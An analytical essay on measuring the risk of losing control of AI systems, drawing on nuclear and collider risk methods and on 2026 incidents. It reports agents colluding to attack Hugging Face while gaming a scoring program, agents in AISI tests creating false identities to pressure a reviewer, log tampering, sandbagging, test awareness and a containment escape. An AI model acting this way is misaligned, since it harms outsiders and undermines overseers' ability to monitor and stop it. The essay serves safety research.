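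Since nobody can check a complete risk model of loss of control against events, Jackson and colleagues suggest checking single steps of it with controlled experiments. For example, researchers could measure how often monitors miss a deceptive AI model and use that rate in place of the 50% the preprint assumes. The measured rate would apply only to AI models and deceptions similar to those in the experiment.

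## What AI tests and incidents can show about loss of control

Measuring how often a monitor misses a deceptive AI would fill one gap in a risk model. AI also has a partial equivalent of each kind of evidence the older fields used, and it has had well-documented near misses since the summer of 2026.

### Ordinary use as a natural experiment

People have used AI models for an enormous number of conversations and tasks without losing control of one. For a model that has been in wide use for a year, that record is good evidence that people won't lose control of it the next day, because the same model will keep doing the same kind of work.

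The record of AI use without a disaster is poor evidence about the next year. Cosmic rays had already produced about 100,000 LHC programmes' worth of collisions on Earth before the machine started. If people use AI as much next year as they have in all the years so far, the AI record covers only one year of use at that level. By the rule of three, the expected number of disasters next year could then still be as high as three.

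Each new model also makes the conditions more severe, as a more powerful collider does, so the record of older models is weak evidence about a model that can do things they could not.

A serious event would not always be visible, either. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered that agents in one of its tests had been acting against real people and organisations for about three days. AISI is now auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour that nobody noticed at the time, according to its *Incident Report*.

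### What a model cannot do

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller could calculate an upper limit on how fast nitrogen burns because they knew the size of nuclei. The nearest equivalent for AI is an inability argument. A developer names an ability that a model would need to escape control, such as copying itself to outside computers and keeping itself running there, and shows by testing that the model lacks it.

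A sound inability argument covers even routes to disaster that nobody has thought of, provided they all require the missing ability. It also holds whatever the model's intentions are, because a model that can't carry out a long plan can't use one to escape.

However, no known law limits what a trained model can do. Testers infer that a model can't do a task because it failed, but it may have failed because they gave it poor tools or instructions, or because it deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) listed sandbagging, long-range autonomy, self-replication and undermining safeguards as research categories, for which the company was still developing tests. It had mature tests for biological and chemical, cybersecurity and self-improvement capabilities. So in April 2025, OpenAI's tests were least developed for several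 of the abilities that a developer would have to rule out to argue that a model is incapable of causing a loss of control.

Testing one agent at a time can also miss what a group can do. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents in an OpenAI evaluation found a way to communicate, although the company had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an evaluation organisation, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research and concluded that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even in a very long run (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, which an agent working alone could not do.

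The biggest difference from a physical limit is that the margin shrinks as AI models improve, whereas nitrogen nuclei react no more readily today than they did in 1946. Suppose, for illustration, that an escape would require an agent to complete tasks ten times as long as any it can manage now, and that the length it can manage doubles every six months. The margin would then last about 20 months, and a hundredfold margin would last only twice as long. Once the margin has gone, the developer has to argue that the model would not use its ability to escape, or that people could stop it.

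Developers could deliberately try to preserve a margin. In late 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Developers could adjust these limits as safety techniques improved. Altman and Brockman argued that even a fully aligned system, one that behaves as people intend, could escape human control if it far exceeded what people can understand.

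The proposal needs a measure of ability, and OpenAI favours perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, combined with other evaluations. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that scores from different laboratories are hard to compare and that perplexity misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A cap on perplexity alone would therefore not limit what a model can do. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published scores, because they come from its internal code.

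### Why a test result may not carry over to use

When a model has a dangerous ability, assessors have to test how it tends to behave. Such tests can change a decision. In September 2026 OpenAI dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal testing. According to *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and would push ahead with tasks without asking permission. The decision relied on comparing two models, and reactor risk studies are also most reliable when used for comparisons.

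Predicting how often a model will misbehave in use is harder, first because a test covers only some of the conditions of use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long-running tasks. When a limited number of staff began to use it, they saw kinds of failure that the tests before deployment had missed. The model's persistence made it more useful but also gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and then restored limited access. Learning from failures in this way is sensible when they are mild, but it cannot work for a failure that people can't reverse.

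Test results also go out of date. Reactor engineers can pool decades of data on one type of pump, but a developer changes a model with each round of training and often replaces it within months. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release and has since deactivated. METR's investigators could read the records of its actions but could not test it under other conditions.

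A test can contain fewer independent trials than runs, because a thousand runs of one model all test a single design. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the Hugging Face attack began, more than 90% joined the attack. Their decisions were not independent, because they shared their training and were also persuading and helping one another. A developer who uses copies of one model to monitor each other would face both problems, so adding copies might improve safety very little.

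The fourth difficulty is that models can recognise when they are being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported that this awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run, as measured from the reasoning that the model writes out before it acts. They also found evidence that recognising a test makes models less likely to misbehave covertly.

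A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and that it does so in a share a of the runs. Only the other runs provide evidence, so n clean runs bound the rate of misbehaviour at

3 / [(1 − a) × n].

If a model completes 3,000 test runs without misbehaving and never recognises that it is being tested, the upper bound on its misbehaviour rate is 0.1%. Recognising 20.6% of the tests raises the bound only to 0.13%, but recognising 90% would raise it to 1%, and 99% to 10%. The measured level of test awareness is therefore less worrying than its increase. The measured level may also be too low, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. And if the model mainly recognises the tests that would provoke serious misbehaviour, the average level of awareness understates the problem.

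Awareness of being tested doesn't always improve behaviour. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew that a program would score them, and the attack grew out of their efforts to fool it. AISI cannot tell to what extent its agents mistook their real targets for part of a fictional exercise, and an agent that made this mistake might behave worse than it would in ordinary use. Tests can therefore understate or overstate how badly a model would behave in ordinary use, depending on what it expects the test to reward and whether it expects real consequences.

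OpenAI has proposed that developers measure how often models recognise tests and stop a training run if the rate passes a set threshold. OpenAI also wants to hide a model's written reasoning from the automated graders used in training, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Otherwise, training could reward a model for reasoning that looks good, and evaluators would lose their main way of detecting when a model recognises a test.

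### Two near misses

The Hugging Face attack began in a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym, in which each agent had to break into a target program through one specified flaw. METR cites an estimate that 30 to 40% of the targets can't be broken into that way, which ExploitGym's developers had not intended. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and discovered one another in the process. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked. Their written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as outside their task and unethical. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July.

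AISI ran a smaller test, with 122 runs of a hacking challenge on a simulated network, using seven models. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet, with 19 actions in all. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created false identities to pressure the reviewer, who refused. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic, and the institute stopped all the runs within about an hour. It has found no resulting harm.

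People regained control in both cases, so the incidents were at most precursors to a loss of control. The agents acted against outsiders for days, using means their operators had not approved, before anyone stopped them.

How alarming that is depends on what the agents were trying to achieve. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot and possibly the last. A milder interpretation is that the agents were cheating on a test. Greenblatt (2026) writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, as opposed to the scoring program. AISI also thinks its agents were trying to complete the task they had been set.

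The milder interpretation is probably right about these agents. It offers limited comfort, because they attacked real organisations just by persistently trying to finish a task, without any wish for power or survival. But an agent that stops when its task is done is easier to control than one that acts to keep itself running, and neither investigation found an agent that did that.

### What the rates measure

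The two incidents provide rates of misbehaviour, which no earlier debate about loss of control had. The meaning of these rates depends heavily on the denominator. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the ExploitGym runs, which means at least 20,000.

| Event | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Joined the Hugging Face attack, out of all agents launched | about 700 of at least 20,000 | under 4% |
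| Joined it, out of all agents on the message board | about 700 of 1,200 | 58% |
| Joined it, out of agents on the board for four hours beforehand | over 480 of 533 | over 90% |
| AISI runs with unsanctioned action, all seven models | 10 of 122 | 8% |
| The same, Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 21% |
| The same, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 3% |
| The same, the other five models together | 0 of 44 | 0% |

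The figure of over 90% applies to agents that were already working together on ways to cheat. It suggests that once such a group has formed, nearly all its members will go along with something worse. The figure of under 4% is closer to the chance that a randomly chosen agent in the test would take part, although agents with impossible tasks were more likely to look for the board.

AISI's average of 8% combines very different models. Nine of the ten runs came from Mythos 5. None came from the other five models, but this is weak evidence that they are safer, because by the rule of three, their true rate could be up to about 7%.

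If the 122 runs had been independent, the 95% interval around the average would be about 4 to 15%. They were not independent, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to one sustained line of activity by one agent. The ten runs therefore provide less information than ten unrelated events would.

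The conditions were also unusual. To measure the models' full abilities, AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. It had not told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not succeed without going beyond its task. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed, so the mistake is only part of the explanation.

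AISI measured how often these models went beyond their task on this challenge, with these permissions and these mistakes. It says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. Its result does rule out the claim that current models would never do this without someone telling them to, because a single case is enough to disprove that claim.

### Parts with failure rates

AI researchers can measure the failure rates of some safeguards much faster than reactor engineers could measure those of pumps and generators. A laboratory can run a monitor on thousands of examples of misbehaviour in a day and count how many it misses.

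But misbehaviour by an AI agent may be harder to recognise than a failed generator. METR used a classifier, a program that sorts records into categories, to find agents interested in tampering with the records of their own actions. It flagged at least 20% of the agents, while earlier estimates with looser criteria gave about 50%. A second classifier found 96 records that agents had actually altered, all in small trials, but it missed at least one case that the investigators already knew about. Calculating the failure rate of such a monitor requires a reliable count of the cases it should have caught, and nobody has one for real incidents.

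Jackson and colleagues add that AI systems can fail in ways that hide the error in their output. Mechanical parts such as pumps don't alter the records of their own failures. METR found no successful attempt to rewrite the main records after the fact during the period it studied, but it could not exclude one, because a perfect deletion would leave no trace.

The investigators also relied on AI for most of the analysis, because they had about 1,300 records, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR noted that the model made many errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying. METR saw no sign that the model lied, but warned that deliberate deception might have gone undetected.

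### The steps nobody has measured

A precursor analysis of the Hugging Face attack would have to estimate how likely the remaining safeguards were to fail. The calculation might look like this:

P(loss of control, given the attack) = P(agents obtain computers that their developer can't switch off) × P(they keep running there after people notice) × P(people cannot regain control in any other way).

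Each step's probability is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. If experts put each of the three probabilities between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10, the product could be anything from one in a billion to one in 1,000. Ten such incidents would then count as between a hundred-millionth and a hundredth of one loss of control. The NRC could give the fire at Browns Ferry a value of 0.4 because it had a model of the plant and data on the equipment that was still working. No comparable data exist for the three steps here.

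METR's investigation was not designed to provide the information an assessor would need to estimate the remaining factors. Its agreement with OpenAI covered seven questions about what the agents did and why. It excluded whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, how the behaviour arose in training and how well the safeguards worked. It also excluded later events, although OpenAI has said that agents went on to compromise more of its own systems after 13 July.

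METR does not know why a large share of the agents in the attack stopped at the same time early on 12 July. If a safeguard or an operator stopped them, that is evidence about how a barrier performed, but if they merely ran out of allotted time, the attack provides little evidence about whether anyone could have stopped them.

The missing factors could matter a lot for GPT-5.6 Sol, because the public version has filters that OpenAI had turned off for the test. METR thinks these filters would probably have blocked many of the actions in the attack, but it did not assess this. For the same reason, the findings from the two incidents don't apply directly to the models that people use every day.

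Estimating a frequency also requires a count of incidents and a measure of exposure. Incident reports are accumulating. METR has documented dozens of incidents at the major AI companies, according to The Decoder, and OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. But an AI assessor would also need a measure of exposure, such as the hours agents worked with internet access, just as the NRC divides the risk from accident precursors by years of reactor operation. More reports could mean that agents are behaving worse, that people are using them more or that companies are looking harder for incidents.

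METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones. American nuclear plants have to report incidents, which is why the NRC's count is fairly complete. Investigations of AI incidents have so far depended more on developers' cooperation. METR stands by its conclusions but admits that, while drafting them, it was influenced by the possibility that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again.

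If the data improve, analysts could use them in a Bayesian network, as Jackson and colleagues suggest. This is a diagram in which the probability of each step depends on the steps before it, and analysts can revise it as test results and incidents arrive. It would avoid treating the steps as independent, but it would still need a starting probability for every step, including those that no incident has reached.

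### Containment against an agent that looks for gaps

Containment can protect people from an AI model during training for the same reason it can protect them from a Martian sample. If a model can't reach the outside world, its developer doesn't yet need to know what it would do there.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes such an approach. Since the Hugging Face attack, the company has disconnected its frontier training computers from the internet, isolated its agents behind several layers of barriers and extended its monitoring. It also has teams of its strongest models look for ways to escape. This resembles testing a Mars capsule in very bad landings, with the advantage that the models may find weaknesses their developers would not have thought to test.

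The record so far gives reasons for doubt. In September 2026, two months after the attack, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and tested its defences. Its agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed before resuming training on 1 October.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had also found several weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

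Finding and fixing flaws makes a system safer, but it doesn't show how many are left. A capsule hits the ground once, at a speed engineers can bound, whereas an AI agent can search for weaknesses by trying many routes, and a later model may find a route that today's strongest models missed. A test by current models is therefore an inability argument about those models, and it weakens as their successors improve. If the testing models were deceptive, they might also find a flaw and not report it.

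AI containment also has to end for the model to be useful. OpenAI says it relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, and more on alignment and system-level controls as a model gains access to real work. It concludes that nobody should rely on sandboxing alone. A Mars sample leaves containment only after sterilisation or tests for life, but a model cannot be sterilised without losing the abilities that make it valuable.

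### Safety cases and their reviewers

No single kind of evidence is sufficient, so developers have begun to combine several in safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as an argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The context matters because an argument about a sealed training run does not carry over to a model working on a customer's computer.

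OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. Ideally these documents would be full safety cases, but OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because unexpected complexity emerges at each new level of capability. By November OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and that a model needed a safety review before moving to the next stage.

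The September guidelines cover only this kind of training. The evidence they call for falls under three headings:

- alignment training, including cleaner training data and penalties for models that exploit flaws in their tasks;
- containment, including repeated attempts to break out;
- monitoring, including records that agents can't alter and alerts that reach a person on call.

Each heading could produce measurements. For example, OpenAI wants a run to pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. A reviewer could plant misbehaviour in a run and count how often the alert fires and the run stops. This would measure the barrier's failure rate, though only for misbehaviour like the planted kind. The alignment evidence is harder to interpret because it comes largely from tests that a model may recognise as tests.

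Some developers already publish an overall conclusion about the risk. In September 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as "low" in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which reports the company's assessment of the model. Such a rating cannot be compared with a numerical limit and, like the "comfortable" margin in the first RHIC review, may reassure people more than it should. Before relying on it, readers have to ask what evidence would have changed it to "moderate", and whether the tests could have produced that evidence if the model had been dangerous.

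Touzet and colleagues argue that neither safety cases nor scores for dangerous abilities can replace a risk model. A safety case does not aim to list every path to harm or estimate how likely each is. An ability score is an input to such an estimate, as the amount of fuel in a reactor is to a study of meltdowns. They want risk models to supply evidence for safety cases. Building risk models first is reasonable for loss of control, but it is a distant goal because people know so little about the later steps.

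It also matters who checks the argument. Under OpenAI's guidelines, several senior managers review each safety case, and any of them can veto the run. The reviewers include the head or vice-president of the research department, the head of safety and the chief scientist, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The managers in charge of a run are accountable for its safety case, which counts in their performance reviews. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group may review decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

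Giving each manager a veto is a strong safeguard against one person's overconfidence, and these managers know the system better than any outsider. But they all work for a company that loses ground to competitors when it stops a run. The physicists who reviewed the LHC had a similar conflict of interest. However, they published their arguments in full and their critics could repeat the calculations, whereas outsiders cannot repeat a test on an AI model without access to it.

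METR's work at OpenAI shows both what outside checks can add and how much they depend on the developer. Three researchers spent six days at the company, which gave them more than 1,000 unedited records and about $400,000 in computing credits. METR took no payment. On their first visit the researchers had only about 285 records, and they significantly revised their account when OpenAI supplied the rest. OpenAI also set the dates the investigation covered and could remove confidential information from the published version. METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing, except where the report notes it.

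Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint body for safety standards by early 2027. Common standards would make safety cases easier to compare and would reduce the competitive disadvantage for a company that takes more care than its rivals. A body run by the developers would still need outside evaluators with access to test models, the right to publish their findings and the authority to check that reported flaws have been fixed.
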